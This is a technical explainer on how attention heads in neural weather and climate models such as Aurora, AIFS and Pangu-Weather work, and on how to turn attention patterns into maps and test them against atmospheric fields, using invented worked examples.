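# Interpreting attention heads in neural weather and climate models

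## What does an attention head do in a weather model?

A neural weather model computes the next state of the atmosphere from one or two earlier states, using relationships learned from decades of past weather. Conventional forecasting programs solve the equations of fluid motion and heat on a grid. Neural models now match or beat them on many standard scores and need a small fraction of the computation to run. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used one operationally since 25 February 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes this system.

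Many of these models are transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer cuts its input into pieces, turns each piece into a vector called a token, and passes information between tokens through units called attention heads. In a weather model, a token represents a patch of the atmosphere, which covers an area and often a range of heights or times. For each patch, a head computes how much information to take from every other patch within its reach, then adds the result to the patch's own vector. Because each amount corresponds to a place, researchers can plot the amounts on a globe. *AtmoRep* (Lessig, Luise and colleagues, 2023) includes maps of this kind that resemble atmospheric waves and a hurricane.

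Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's outputs by its internal parts, can help determine whether such a resemblance means anything. It aims to find which component computes what, in enough detail to predict how changing a component will change the output. For a weather model, a finished explanation might be that a certain head brings in information about humidity upwind, backed by evidence that removing the head makes humidity forecasts go wrong in the expected way.

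Forecasters have a practical interest in what attention heads do, because a model can apparently score well while getting a major circulation wrong. AIFS version 1.1 produced vertical winds that were too strong at the top of the atmosphere, and its Hadley circulation (the large overturning of tropical air) did not form properly. Version 2 corrected both, but Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the correction did not lead directly to better verification scores. An earlier version of AIFS forecast negative rainfall, and in places more convective rain than total rain. Moldovan and colleagues fixed this by adding functions at the end of the network that force outputs into the permitted range. This improved the rain forecasts but did not explain what had gone wrong inside the network.

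Scientists have a different hope, that a network trained on the observed record may have picked up relationships nobody has put into equations. Lessig and colleagues want their model to serve scientific inquiry much as physical climate models do now. This hope can lead to wishful thinking. Microsoft's Aurora model was trained to reduce the mean absolute error of its forecasts, and a network can do that with any regularity in the data, physical or not. The objective therefore doesn't support the claim in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) that pre-training "forces" the network to learn a physically consistent representation, and researchers need to test whether the regularities it uses are physical.

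### One six-hour step

Most of these models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, an hourly reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. Its standard grid has 721 latitudes and 1,440 longitudes, spaced a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator.

Aurora is a convenient model to follow through a single step. It takes two successive states of the atmosphere as input. *Can Deep Neural Networks Improve Compression of Very Large Scientific Data?* (2026) lists 4 surface variables and 5 atmospheric variables on 13 pressure levels, from 1000 hPa near the ground to 50 hPa in the stratosphere. Each state therefore consists of 69 global maps, or roughly 72 million numbers.

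An encoder cuts the maps into patches and turns each patch, at each pressure level, into a vector of 512 numbers. It then compresses the 13 levels into three "latent" levels (*Enabling joint chemical and meteorological data assimilation with an atmospheric foundation model*, 2026). These are learned mixtures internal to the network and need not match three heights. The resulting tokens already blend temperature, wind, humidity and several altitudes.

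The backbone, a deep stack of layers that contains most of Aurora's attention heads, then advances the tokens by six hours. It is shaped like a U-Net. The encoding half merges neighbouring tokens into coarser ones and the decoding half splits them again, so some layers work on fine detail and others on continental scales. *McCast* (2026), a rainfall model built on Aurora, lists 10 blocks of 16 heads each, or 160 heads, in the second stage of the encoding half alone.

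Finally, a decoder turns the tokens back into maps of temperature, wind and other variables six hours later. For a longer forecast, the model repeats this step with its own output as input, forty times for ten days. AIFS has the same overall design and also predicts the state six hours ahead from two input states. Its encoder maps the quarter-degree input onto a coarser internal grid of 40,320 points, about one degree apart, and each point becomes a token.

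### The attention formula

Suppose a layer receives $n$ tokens of $D$ numbers each, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$. A head holds three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and multiplies $X$ by each of them. This gives three shorter vectors per token: a query (a row of $Q = XW_Q$), a key (a row of $K = XW_K$) and a value (a row of $V = XW_V$). Queries and keys have $d$ numbers each. The head then computes

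$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + B\right)V .$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ is an $n \times n$ table of dot products, one for every pair of a receiving token (its query) and a sending token (its key). A large dot product means that the two vectors point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors have many components. The position bias $B$, which some models leave out, is a table of learned numbers that depend on the positions of the two tokens but not on the weather. The softmax takes the exponential of every score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so each receiving token's weights are positive and add up to one. The resulting table of weights is the head's attention pattern for that input.

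In an example with invented numbers, a head with $d = 4$ has a receiving patch over Ireland, whose query is (2, 1, 0, 1). The patch can attend to itself and three neighbours. The keys are (1, 1, 0, 0) for Ireland, (2, 1, 0, 1) for the Atlantic to the west, (0, 1, 1, 1) for the sea to the north and (0, 0, 2, 0) for Britain to the east.

| Sending patch | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight without bias | Weight with a bias of −2 on the west |
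|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 3 | 1.5 | 0.158 | 0.410 |
| Atlantic (west) | 6 | 3.0 | 0.710 | 0.249 |
| North | 2 | 1.0 | 0.096 | 0.249 |
| Britain (east) | 0 | 0.0 | 0.035 | 0.092 |

In a model with a position bias, part of any attention pattern comes from a table that doesn't depend on the weather. Without a bias, 71% of Ireland's attention weight goes to the Atlantic, its western neighbour. A bias of −2 on the Atlantic moves the largest weight to Ireland itself, even though no atmospheric value has changed. A large weight on the Atlantic when air is arriving from the west therefore doesn't prove that the head is responding to the wind.

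Adding the same constant to all four scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so a weight shows how a patch scored relative to the others but not whether any of them was very useful. The weights sum to one even when no patch contains information the head can use.

### What the head moves

A head's queries and keys determine which tokens it takes information from. The information it passes on depends on the values and on another learned matrix, $W_O$, which maps the head's result back to the $D$ numbers of a token.

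The four patches in the example could have values of (0, 1) for Ireland, (3, 0) for the Atlantic, (−1, 2) for the north and (1, 1) for Britain. Weighted by the column without bias, these sum to (2.07, 0.39), and almost all of the first number comes from the Atlantic. If the Atlantic's value were (0, 0) but its key stayed the same, the attention weights would not change, so a map of them would look the same, with 71% of the weight still pointing west. The sum, however, would fall to (−0.06, 0.39).

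The attention pattern changes with every input, but $W_V$ and $W_O$ are fixed after training, so the head always reads the same linear combinations from its source tokens and writes them into the same directions of the receiving token. In principle, one could therefore describe a head by a rule for how it chooses sources and a fixed description of what it moves. Supporting the claim that a head "transports moisture" requires both.

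A layer has several heads working side by side, and their results add up. Write $A^{(h)}_{ij}$ for the weight with which token $i$ draws on token $j$ in head $h$, and leave normalisation aside for a moment. The token's new vector is

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j} A^{(h)}_{ij}\, x_j W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)} .$$

The old vector $x_i$ stays in the sum. A small network then processes each token separately and adds its own output, and the next layer repeats the procedure. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), a version of AIFS for forecasts up to 46 days ahead, has 16 layers of 8 heads and tokens of 1,024 numbers. Its 128 heads therefore add to the same 1,024 numbers, layer by layer. If the model divides those numbers equally among the heads in a layer, as is usual, each head's queries and keys are 128 numbers long.

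Because all outputs are added to one sum, a later head can cancel what an earlier head wrote. Tokens also become less local in later layers. Once an early head has copied information about the Atlantic into the token for Ireland, a head in layer ten that attends to Ireland may be retrieving that Atlantic information, even though its attention map would show Ireland.

Normalisation affects how each head's contribution is calculated, and the effect differs between models. AIFS rescales the tokens before they enter the attention layer ("pre-norm", according to *AIFS-COMPO* (2026), its air-quality version), so the heads' outputs are added to the stream unchanged. Aurora rescales the combined output of all the heads in a layer just before adding it to the stream. One head's contribution therefore depends on how large the others' outputs are, and the layer's output can be written as a sum over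 heads only once the scaling factor for that input is known. Aurora's U-Net adds another difficulty because it merges and splits tokens, so the stream does not keep the same positions from start to finish.

### What heads can reach in four designs

An attention head can weigh only the tokens that the model's design lets it attend to, and the computation required largely determines how many those are. If every one of the 40,320 tokens in AIFS could attend to every other, each head would need to compute about 1.6 billion attention weights in each layer at every step. Model builders have developed several ways to avoid this.

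| Model | What one token covers | What a head can draw on in one layer | How position enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtmoRep | a block of space and time, for one physical field | every token in a regional block | encoding of the place within the block, plus global coordinates and time |
| Pangu-Weather | a three-dimensional patch | tokens in the same three-dimensional window | learned bias $B$ |
| Aurora | a patch at one latent level | tokens in the same three-dimensional window, with windows shifted between layers | absolute encodings added by the encoder; no $B$ |
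| AIFS | the whole column above a point on a one-degree grid | tokens in a sliding window along latitude bands | sines and cosines of latitude and longitude among the inputs |

Lessig and colleagues left attention unrestricted in AtmoRep but used a smaller domain. A typical input spans 36 hours, five levels and 1,800 by 3,600 km. One layout they mention has 12 tokens in time and 6 by 12 in space at each level, or 4,320 tokens per field, each covering about 300 km and three hours. A head can compare any two of these tokens, even at different hours. Aurora and AIFS combine their two input times in each token, so no backbone head in either model can attend to an earlier hour.

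AtmoRep also has a separate transformer for each physical field, such as temperature, humidity or vorticity (the local spin of the air). Extra heads connect the fields by cross-attention, taking queries from one field's tokens and keys and values from another's. The design therefore determines which two fields each of these heads connects, such as wind and temperature. In the other three designs the tokens mix variables, so an attention weight identifies a location but not which variable mattered there. Keeping the fields separate is a large advantage for physical interpretation, perhaps larger than AtmoRep's unrestricted attention.

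Pangu-Weather, which Kaifeng Bi and colleagues at Huawei trained on 39 years of ERA5, lets each token exchange information only with others in its window, a box of neighbouring tokens in height, latitude and longitude. Fixed windows would separate neighbours on either side of a boundary, so the model shifts the windows in alternate layers, an idea taken from an image network called the Swin Transformer. For example, if eight tokens in a line are divided into windows of four, tokens 4 and 5 are adjacent but in different windows. Shifting the windows by two puts tokens 3 to 6 in the same window. Information can therefore travel far over many layers even though each head works locally.

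An ordinary Swin bias depends only on the offset between two tokens, which suits photographs because an object looks the same anywhere in the frame. Absolute position matters in weather because the Coriolis effect varies with latitude, grid cells narrow towards the poles, and the atmosphere behaves differently at different pressure levels. Pangu-Weather's "Earth-specific" bias therefore has separate values for windows at different latitudes and heights, but uses the same values at every longitude. NVIDIA's *Source code for physicsnemo.nn.module.attention_layers* contains an attention layer of this type, with windows in pressure level, latitude and longitude. These biases could encode, for example, that useful information tends to come from the east in the trade winds and from the west in middle latitudes. That would be a physical regularity of the average climate, so an attention map that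 matched the prevailing wind would not show that the head responds to the wind on a given day.

Aurora keeps the shifted windows and drops the bias. Its encoder adds to every token a set of sines and cosines that identify its position on the globe, and any effect of position has to pass through queries and keys along with the weather. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* infers that the heads attend to absolute locations rather than to relative distances. The inference is weaker than it looks. For a position $p$ and a frequency $\omega$,

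$$\cos(\omega p_i)\cos(\omega p_j) + \sin(\omega p_i)\sin(\omega p_j) = \cos\big(\omega(p_i - p_j)\big),$$

and the left-hand side is just a dot product of two encodings. Suitable query and key matrices can therefore produce scores that depend on the displacement between patches and on nothing else. Aurora's heads may use absolute places, relative offsets or a mixture of both, and only measurements on the trained heads could settle which.

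AIFS uses a sliding window, in which each token has its own window, but descriptions of the details vary. Moldovan and colleagues describe a sliding window, while Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026), in *REPRESENTING THE SURFACE OCEAN IN ECMWF'S DATA-DRIVEN FORECASTING SYSTEM AIFS*, describe windows structured along latitude bands. *AIFS-SUBS* describes spiral bands, and *AIFS-COMPO* describes "shifted window attention". The difference affects how to read attention maps, because fixed blocks have hard edges that can show up in a pattern, while a true sliding window has no such edges between neighbours. ECMWF develops AIFS in an open-source framework, so readers can check the code to see which method it uses. Each AIFS token also contains the full depth of the atmosphere at its point, so a processor head's weights alone cannot distinguish attention to the jet stream from attention to the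 surface air beneath it.

A fairly local head could model advection, the carrying of heat and moisture by the wind, in one step. A jet-stream wind of 50 metres per second covers 1,080 km in six hours, which is about ten points on the AIFS internal grid and fewer than four AtmoRep tokens. In the windowed designs, links between the weather of distant regions have to pass through several layers or, in Aurora, through the coarse levels of the U-Net, where a window of the same number of tokens spans a greater distance. A single head's attention map in those models is therefore unlikely to show these links.

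### GraphCast has no comparable heads

A good deal of interpretability research on weather models uses Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which is a graph neural network, not a transformer. Its internal vectors sit at the nodes of a mesh around the globe, and information travels along fixed connections between nodes. For each connection, a small network computes a message from the vectors at both ends, and the receiving node adds up the incoming messages. GraphCast does not compare queries with keys or use a softmax to give the senders weights that sum to one. One could map the size of the messages, but the map would not show an attention pattern.

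GraphCast is also small, with 36.7 million learned parameters to Aurora's 1.3 billion, which is probably part of its appeal to researchers who study models' internals. Their findings can show what physical information a weather network holds, but they are not evidence about what an attention head does.

Some graph networks also have attention heads. The encoder and decoder of AIFS are graph networks, and *AIFS-COMPO* describes them as having multi-head attention along their connections. Those heads move information between the forecast grid and the internal grid. The heads in the transformer between the encoder and decoder move it across the globe from token to token.

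### The 2026 versions of Aurora and AIFS

Both Aurora and AIFS received major updates in 2026, and neither developer has announced a new form of attention in the main network.

Microsoft released Aurora 1.5 in July. *Aurora 1.5* (Weyn, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents the model as a fine-tuning of the original, meaning that training continued from the old weights. Microsoft's announcement lists 22 more variables, hourly forecasts and an ensemble (a set of forecasts that differ by random perturbations). The model card adds that the network now receives the lead time, or how far ahead to forecast, as an adjustable input. Neither the announcement nor the model card mentions a change to windows or heads.

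The additions may still affect what the heads do. *Xaurora* (2026) explains that in the original Aurora, the lead time enters the backbone through its normalisation layers. Those layers rescale what the heads add to the residual stream, so a head may contribute a great deal to a one-hour forecast and little to a six-hour one. Microsoft's ensemble version puts its random noise into the same kind of conditioning pathway, so two ensemble members that start from identical weather can have different tokens after the first layer and different attention patterns in later layers. Anyone who publishes an attention map from such a model would have to give the lead time and the noise sample along with the date.

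AIFS version 2 went into service on 12 May 2026, according to ECMWF. Clare and colleagues state that the single-forecast version kept its core architecture. The ensemble version has a new training loss, and extra connections in its decoder change how information gets back to the forecast grid. In the experimental ocean models of Hahner and colleagues, the processor keeps its 16 layers and latitude-band windows, but each token grows from 1,024 to 1,536 numbers to make room for currents, salinity and sea ice.

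An attention head's function can change between model versions even if the architecture stays the same. ECMWF trained version 2 with new variables and new data, so the fifth head of the third layer may not do what it did in version 1. A physical interpretation of a head applies only to one set of trained weights, and researchers have to test it again after an update.

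## How is an attention pattern turned into a map of the atmosphere?

An attention pattern has one weight for every pair of tokens, while a map has one value per place. To make a map, a researcher therefore has to discard most of the weights, and the choice of which to discard can determine whether the map resembles the weather.

### Recording the weights

Weather models usually discard their attention weights as they run. Memory-saving routines such as FlashAttention compute the softmax in small blocks and never store the full table. In ASTRA, the model Choi and Hong (2026) describe in *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution with two-sided transport attention*, the weights of one attention block would take 25 GB per forecast if every point of a one-degree grid attended to every other. A researcher therefore captures the queries and keys, which are much smaller,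 and recomputes the softmax outside the model.

Attention windows reduce the number of weights. In *Aurora* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024), the model's attention window spans two latent levels, 12 patches in longitude and 6 in latitude, or 144 tokens. At quarter-degree resolution, each patch spans one degree. The model has one latent surface level and three latent atmospheric levels, so the backbone starts with about 259,000 tokens. One head in an early layer then has about 37 million weights per forecast step, which take up 75 MB at 16 bits each. With full attention, it would have 67 billion weights.

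Few maps need all of them. A map of where one place draws its information from needs only one query and the keys it can attend to. For a global average, the researcher can work through the receiving tokens in batches and keep a running total.

### Rows and columns

As before, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. Row $i$ shows where place $i$ gets its information. Column $j$ holds the weights that every place gives to place $j$, and its average, $c_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_{ij}$, shows how much attention place $j$ receives. The table below extends the Ireland example with invented rows for the other three patches.

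| Receiving patch | Ireland | Atlantic | North | Britain | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Atlantic | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| North | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Britain | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| **Column average** | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.06 | |

The row averages are all 0.25, and no head or weather situation could make them anything else. The softmax weights in a row add up to one, so

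$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}.$$

Averaging the array over the wrong axis gives a map with the same value everywhere. This mistake is easy to miss because plotting software stretches the colour scale to fit the data, which can make rounding errors look like structure.

Readers of a map captioned "average attention" therefore need to know whether the average runs over receivers, heads, layers, dates or several of these, and whether anyone rescaled the values. *TopoFlow* (2026), which presents an air-quality model, plots attention weights over the Tianshan mountains for three versions of the network, with means between 0.44 and 0.48. Raw softmax weights can average 0.44 only if each patch has about two patches to attend to, so these values have presumably been rescaled. It may still be fine to compare the three versions with each other, but comparing their values with another model's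 would mean little.

Column averages, unlike row averages, can differ widely between places. In ASTRA, each tile of 8 by 8 points on the one-degree grid selects eight tiles to read from in detail. Choi and Hong found that these selections alone would leave 38% of the tiles unselected, so their model also lets each tile select tiles to write to. In the baseline version of *TopoFlow*, most patches attend to the same few others, which produces vertical stripes in the matrix of weights. The striped columns have high averages, and the rows are nearly identical. A row map for one valley would then have the same bright spots as a row map for any other, so it is worth plotting several rows before interpreting one as a link between two places.

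### Putting the weights back on the globe

Models with shifted windows usually roll the whole grid sideways before cutting it into windows, so tokens that leave at one edge come back in at the other. After the attention step they roll it back, and *Tyche* (2026), another windowed weather model, writes this out as an explicit inverse shift. Weights captured between the two rolls are in the displaced order. In one dimension, with $N$ tokens numbered from zero, windows of $w$ tokens and a shift of $s$, slot $m$ of window $k$ holds token

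$$n = (kw + m + s) \bmod N .$$

Aurora shifts its windows by half their size in longitude, latitude and level in every other layer. Its tokens double in width at each coarser stage, so forgetting the shift causes larger errors in the map at those stages.

| Aurora stage | Token width | Window (longitude × latitude) | Shift in longitude, at 45° N | Shift in latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finest | 1° | 12° × 6° | 472 km | 334 km |
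| Middle | 2° | 24° × 12° | 943 km | 667 km |
| Coarsest | 4° | 48° × 24° | 1,887 km | 1,334 km |

A wind of 20 metres per second carries air 432 km in six hours, so even the smallest east–west error, 472 km, could make attention appear to lie just upwind of a storm. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* describes the same problem in a different method, which traces relevance backwards through a small version of Aurora. The paper fixes it by mapping every shifted value back to its exact original index.

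Rolling also puts tokens from the far north and the far south into the same window. *Searth Transformer* (2026) keeps a mask that stops them from exchanging information, but removes the mask between the eastern and western edges, where the atmosphere is continuous. With Aurora's window size and a mask like this, a token in the three rows nearest a pole would have 72 keys instead of 144 in a shifted layer. Its weights would be twice as large on average, so row maps near the poles would look brighter for no meteorological reason. Dividing each weight by the uniform weight for its row (1/72 or 1/144) removes this effect.

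Once the tokens are in the right order, each one needs coordinates. Bodnar and colleagues encode an Aurora token's position as the average latitude and longitude of its patch, and a map can use the same point. Aurora's latent levels have no altitude, so a researcher can plot the attention to each level separately or sum it across levels, but can't label any level "850 hPa". In AtmoRep, tokens also have a time, so a row of the attention matrix becomes a short series of maps.

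Patches on a latitude–longitude grid shrink towards the poles. Aurora's encoder already contains the formula for their area, since it tells the network how large each patch is:

$$a = R^2(\sin\varphi_2 - \sin\varphi_1)(\theta_2 - \theta_1),$$

where $R$ is the Earth's radius, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are the latitudes of the patch's edges and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ their longitudes, in radians. A one-degree patch at the equator covers about 12,360 km² and one touching the pole covers 108 km², yet both count equally in a plain column average. Patches poleward of 60° are a third of all the tokens but cover 13% of the Earth. Weighting the receivers by area, $c_j = \sum_i a_i A_{ij} / \sum_i a_i$, corrects for this. If the map is supposed to show attention per square kilometre, the researcher also has to divide by the area of the sending patch, $a_j$. AIFS needs much less correction. Its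 40,320 points have about 12,650 km² each on average, close to the size of a one-degree patch at the equator, which suggests that they are spaced fairly evenly.

The last step is to put the physical field and the attention map on the same grid. ERA5 has 16 values for each one-degree patch. Averaging them is safer than interpolating the attention map to a quarter of a degree, because interpolation adds smooth gradients that weren't in the original map and turns one data point into 16. For wind, the eastward and northward components should be averaged separately. The field should come from the input time, unless the claim is about the forecast.

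### What averaging over heads and layers hides

A model with 128 heads gives 128 maps for every date, and averaging them can hide what individual heads do. If one head puts 0.7 of its weight on the western neighbour and another puts 0.7 on the eastern one, their average is symmetric, although each head has a clear direction that might be meaningful. Averaging over layers has a further problem, because the Atlantic token in layer ten no longer holds only the Atlantic's weather.

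A plain average also counts a head that contributes almost nothing to its layer's output as much as one that dominates it. One remedy is to map the size of what a head moves, $\lVert A_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O \rVert$, instead of the weight $A_{ij}$ alone. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach on language models. Applied to the values in the Ireland example (leaving out $W_O$), it raises the Atlantic's share from 71% to 83%. If the Atlantic's value were (0, 0), its share would fall to zero and the north would become the largest source. Mapping size seems like the better default for a weather model too, but it ignores direction, so two large contributions that cancel would both look important.

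Kobayashi and colleagues later included the small network that follows each attention layer in their analysis. This network processes each token separately, but it can still change the map because each token's input already mixes information from several places, and the network can amplify some of it and suppress the rest. They measured the change as one minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after this step. Across layers, it averaged 0.21 in the language model BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, another language model, though later parts of the same layer undid some of it.

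### Attention rollout

Attention rollout is a way of combining layers that keeps track of where information started. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced it for language models. They average the heads in each layer, mix the result equally with the identity matrix $I$ (which stands for the part of each token that stays where it is), and multiply the layers together:

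$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)} .$$

$R_{ij}$ sums over every path by which information could get from input token $j$ to final token $i$. If both layers of a two-layer model use the four-patch table, Ireland's weight on the Atlantic is 0.355 after one layer and 0.54 after two, because some information from the Atlantic reaches Ireland in the second layer or through another patch.

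Rollout makes strong assumptions. It gives equal weight to a token's old vector and the attention output in every layer, and it weights all heads equally. It leaves out the value and output matrices, normalisation and the small per-token networks, so a path can have a high score even if it carries no useful information.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time to see how much the prediction depended on it, then compared the results with the attention weights. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment task with a larger model, where they compared against input gradients, neither correlation exceeded 0.13. How much rollout improves on raw attention apparently depends on the task.

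TeleViT is a good example from Earth science. Prapas, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *TeleViT1.0*, built it to forecast where wildfires will burn, up to four months ahead. It has 25 tokens for the target region, 72 for a coarse view of the whole globe and 100 for climate indices such as the North Atlantic Oscillation (10 indices over 10 months). Only the local tokens feed the forecast, so the rows of interest in $R$ are the local ones, which split into three blocks:

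$$R_{\text{local}} = \begin{bmatrix} R_{\text{local}\leftarrow\text{local}} & R_{\text{local}\leftarrow\text{global}} & R_{\text{local}\leftarrow\text{index}} \end{bmatrix}.$$

Local tokens had the highest mean weights and index tokens generally the lowest. The identity matrix favours the tokens that are already there, but that alone probably didn't produce this difference, because with perfectly even attention in all eight layers it would raise the mean local weight by only about 3%. The size of the groups matters more. There are four times as many index tokens as local tokens, so even if a local token got twice the weight of an index token, the indices would still receive twice as much in total.

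Inputs with low weights were still useful. At a lead of about four months, TeleViT's area under the precision–recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.603 with the global tokens and 0.582 without them. Adding only the indices gave 0.585. Prapas and colleagues think the model takes a blurry general context from the global tokens. They also warn against treating attention to East Asia, or to the Arctic Oscillation two months earlier, as a mechanism behind fires in southern Africa.

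In deep models, rollout can also produce nearly the same map for every patch. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) uses the Dobrushin coefficient $\kappa$ to measure how much the rows of $R$ differ. It is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. If $\kappa$ is close to zero, the rows are nearly identical and only the column averages carry information. For a product of layers, $\kappa$ can't exceed the product of the layers' own coefficients. The four-patch table, after mixing with the identity, has $\kappa = 0.70$, so sixteen such layers give at most $0.70^{16} \approx 0.003$. Every patch then draws about 75% from the Atlantic, 13% from Ireland, 7% from the north and 5% from Britain, and the rollout map for Ireland is practically the same as the one for Britain.

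Biccari and colleagues found that this contraction did strengthen with depth in the trained models they studied, which estimate people's age from metabolic measurements. A weather model with local windows should contract more slowly, since distant rows share no senders for many layers. But $\kappa$ is a maximum over all pairs of rows, so two neighbouring places could have almost identical rollout maps long before $\kappa$ gets small.

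Rollout also takes more work in windowed models. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies rollout to an ordinary vision transformer but not to a Swin model. Applying it to Aurora would require unshifting each window's weights, placing them in a global matrix with zeros elsewhere, and adding matrices for the merging and splitting of tokens and for the connections that skip the coarse layers. Aurora also rescales the attention output before adding it to the layer's input, so rollout's equal weighting of the two is hard to defend. *GMAR* (2025) replaces the plain average over heads with weights based on gradients. This fixes a different weakness, and the researcher must first choose which model output to compute the gradients from.

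### Separating weather from position

A head's score for a pair of tokens, before the softmax, is often easier to interpret than the weight. In a model with a position bias it is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{ij},$$

and $B_{ij}$ is the same on every date. In the Ireland example, the Atlantic's score had a weather part of 3.0 and a position part of −2. A softmax of $B$ alone gives a map of the head's fixed preferences, which is a useful thing to plot next to the real one.

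The first term is not purely weather, however. If each token is a sum of a weather vector $e$ and a position encoding $p$, and $M = W_Q W_K^{\top}/\sqrt{d}$, then

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} = e_i M e_j^{\top} + e_i M p_j^{\top} + p_i M e_j^{\top} + p_i M p_j^{\top}.$$

Only the last term is fixed. Through the second term, the weather at the receiving place can increase attention to certain positions, and any head that responds to wind direction would probably rely on something like this. In Aurora, the split should be exact in the first backbone layer if the encodings of patch size and time are counted separately, because normalisation comes after attention there. In later layers, weather and position are mixed.

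A cruder method works in any layer. The researcher averages $s_{ij}$ over many dates for the same pair of tokens, then treats the average as fixed and each day's deviation from it as weather, just as meteorologists split temperature into a climatology and an anomaly. Aurora's tokens also encode the hour and the time of year, so the dates should share a season and an hour. The fixed part will still contain the response to average weather, such as the trade winds. If only the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are available, their logarithms are enough, because $\ln A_{ij} = s_{ij} - \ln\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$ and the last term is constant along a row. Subtracting the row's mean removes it.

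Averaging over dates is also the practical option for *Tyche*, which adds a learned position vector to each token and then rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on their position in the window. The rotation acts on everything in the queries and keys, including information about the weather, so there is no separate table like $B$ to subtract from the scores.

Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, measured such a split between location and content in CLARA, a small model that forecasts directly from weather stations. CLARA subtracts a penalty from each attention score, proportional to the station's distance from the point upwind where the air should be coming from. The penalty also depends on a learned coefficient, which on 96 Korean stations falls from 1.41 for a one-hour forecast to 0.05 for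 a 48-hour forecast. A penalty matters less when the other scores vary more, so Yi and Seo divided the spread of the penalty by the scale of the content scores. This ratio fell from 1.25 to 0.04, which means location strongly affected attention in the one-hour forecasts and had almost no effect at 48 hours.

### Measuring physical alignment

With both maps on one grid, a researcher can put a number on the resemblance. The simplest is a spatial correlation between an attention map $m$ and a field $f$, weighted by area:

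$$r = \frac{\sum_j a_j (m_j - \bar m)(f_j - \bar f)}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j (m_j - \bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j a_j (f_j - \bar f)^2}},$$

where the bars stand for area-weighted means. Attention is often concentrated in a few places, and a handful of patches can then determine $r$, so it makes sense to compute a rank correlation as well. Judging whether $r$ is larger than chance is difficult, since neighbouring patches have similar weather.

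For a storm, overlap with a mask is a more natural measure. The researcher marks the storm's patches and adds up the attention inside them. If the storm covers 3% of the area and receives 12% of the attention, it gets four times its even share. Another option is to take the 3% of the area with the most attention and divide the area it shares with the storm by the total area the two cover. If half of this high-attention area lies inside the storm, the result is 1.5/4.5, or 0.33, compared with about 0.015 for a random choice. The first measure uses all the weights, while the second depends on a cutoff but is less sensitive to a single patch with very high attention. With windowed attention, a row map can only cover the part of the storm inside the receiver's window, and the even share has to be calculated within that window.

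Neither measure includes direction. For transport by the wind, the mean displacement of a head's attention is more informative:

$$d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(x_j - x_i).$$

Here $x_j - x_i$ is the displacement from the receiver to the sender, in kilometres east and north. For the Ireland row without bias, the east–west part is $-0.710 + 0.035$, or about 0.68 patches to the west. In a steady wind $u_i$, air that reaches place $i$ after a time $\Delta t$ started at a displacement of $-u_i\,\Delta t$ from it, so the $d_i$ of an upwind head should point in the direction of $-u_i$.

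### Working through the advection test

What follows is an illustrative test, not a published result. Take a westerly wind of 20 metres per second at 45° N. In six hours it carries air

$$20 \times 21{,}600 = 432{,}000 \text{ m} = 432 \text{ km}.$$

A degree of longitude is about 78.6 km there, so the air starts roughly 5.5 one-degree patches to the west. A head that put all its attention on that starting point would have $d_i = (-432, 0)$ km.

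A transformer head could in principle do this. Along one dimension, suppose that its score combines a fixed preference for nearby patches with a term in which the wind at the receiver multiplies the sender's position:

$$s_{ij} = -\frac{(x_j - x_i)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \alpha\,u_i x_j .$$

Completing the square shows that the score is highest at $x_j = x_i - \alpha\sigma^2 u_i$, which is upwind by a distance proportional to the wind speed. If $\alpha\sigma^2$ equals six hours, the head attends most to the right place, where air moving at $u_i$ would have been six hours earlier. The position part of the score is half of this mechanism, although it looks like a nuisance in the previous section's split.

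But a real advection head need not attend that far away. Sixteen layers could cover the 432 km by each moving the feature 27 km, about a third of a patch. A weight of 0.34 on the western neighbour and 0.66 on the token itself would produce that shift in each layer, and nobody looking at one map would recognise a six-hour trajectory. *Learning to Advect* (2026) reports a related limit in convolutional networks, which are also local. In a pure transport task, they could learn to move a feature only as far as their layers reached in total, and failed badly beyond that.

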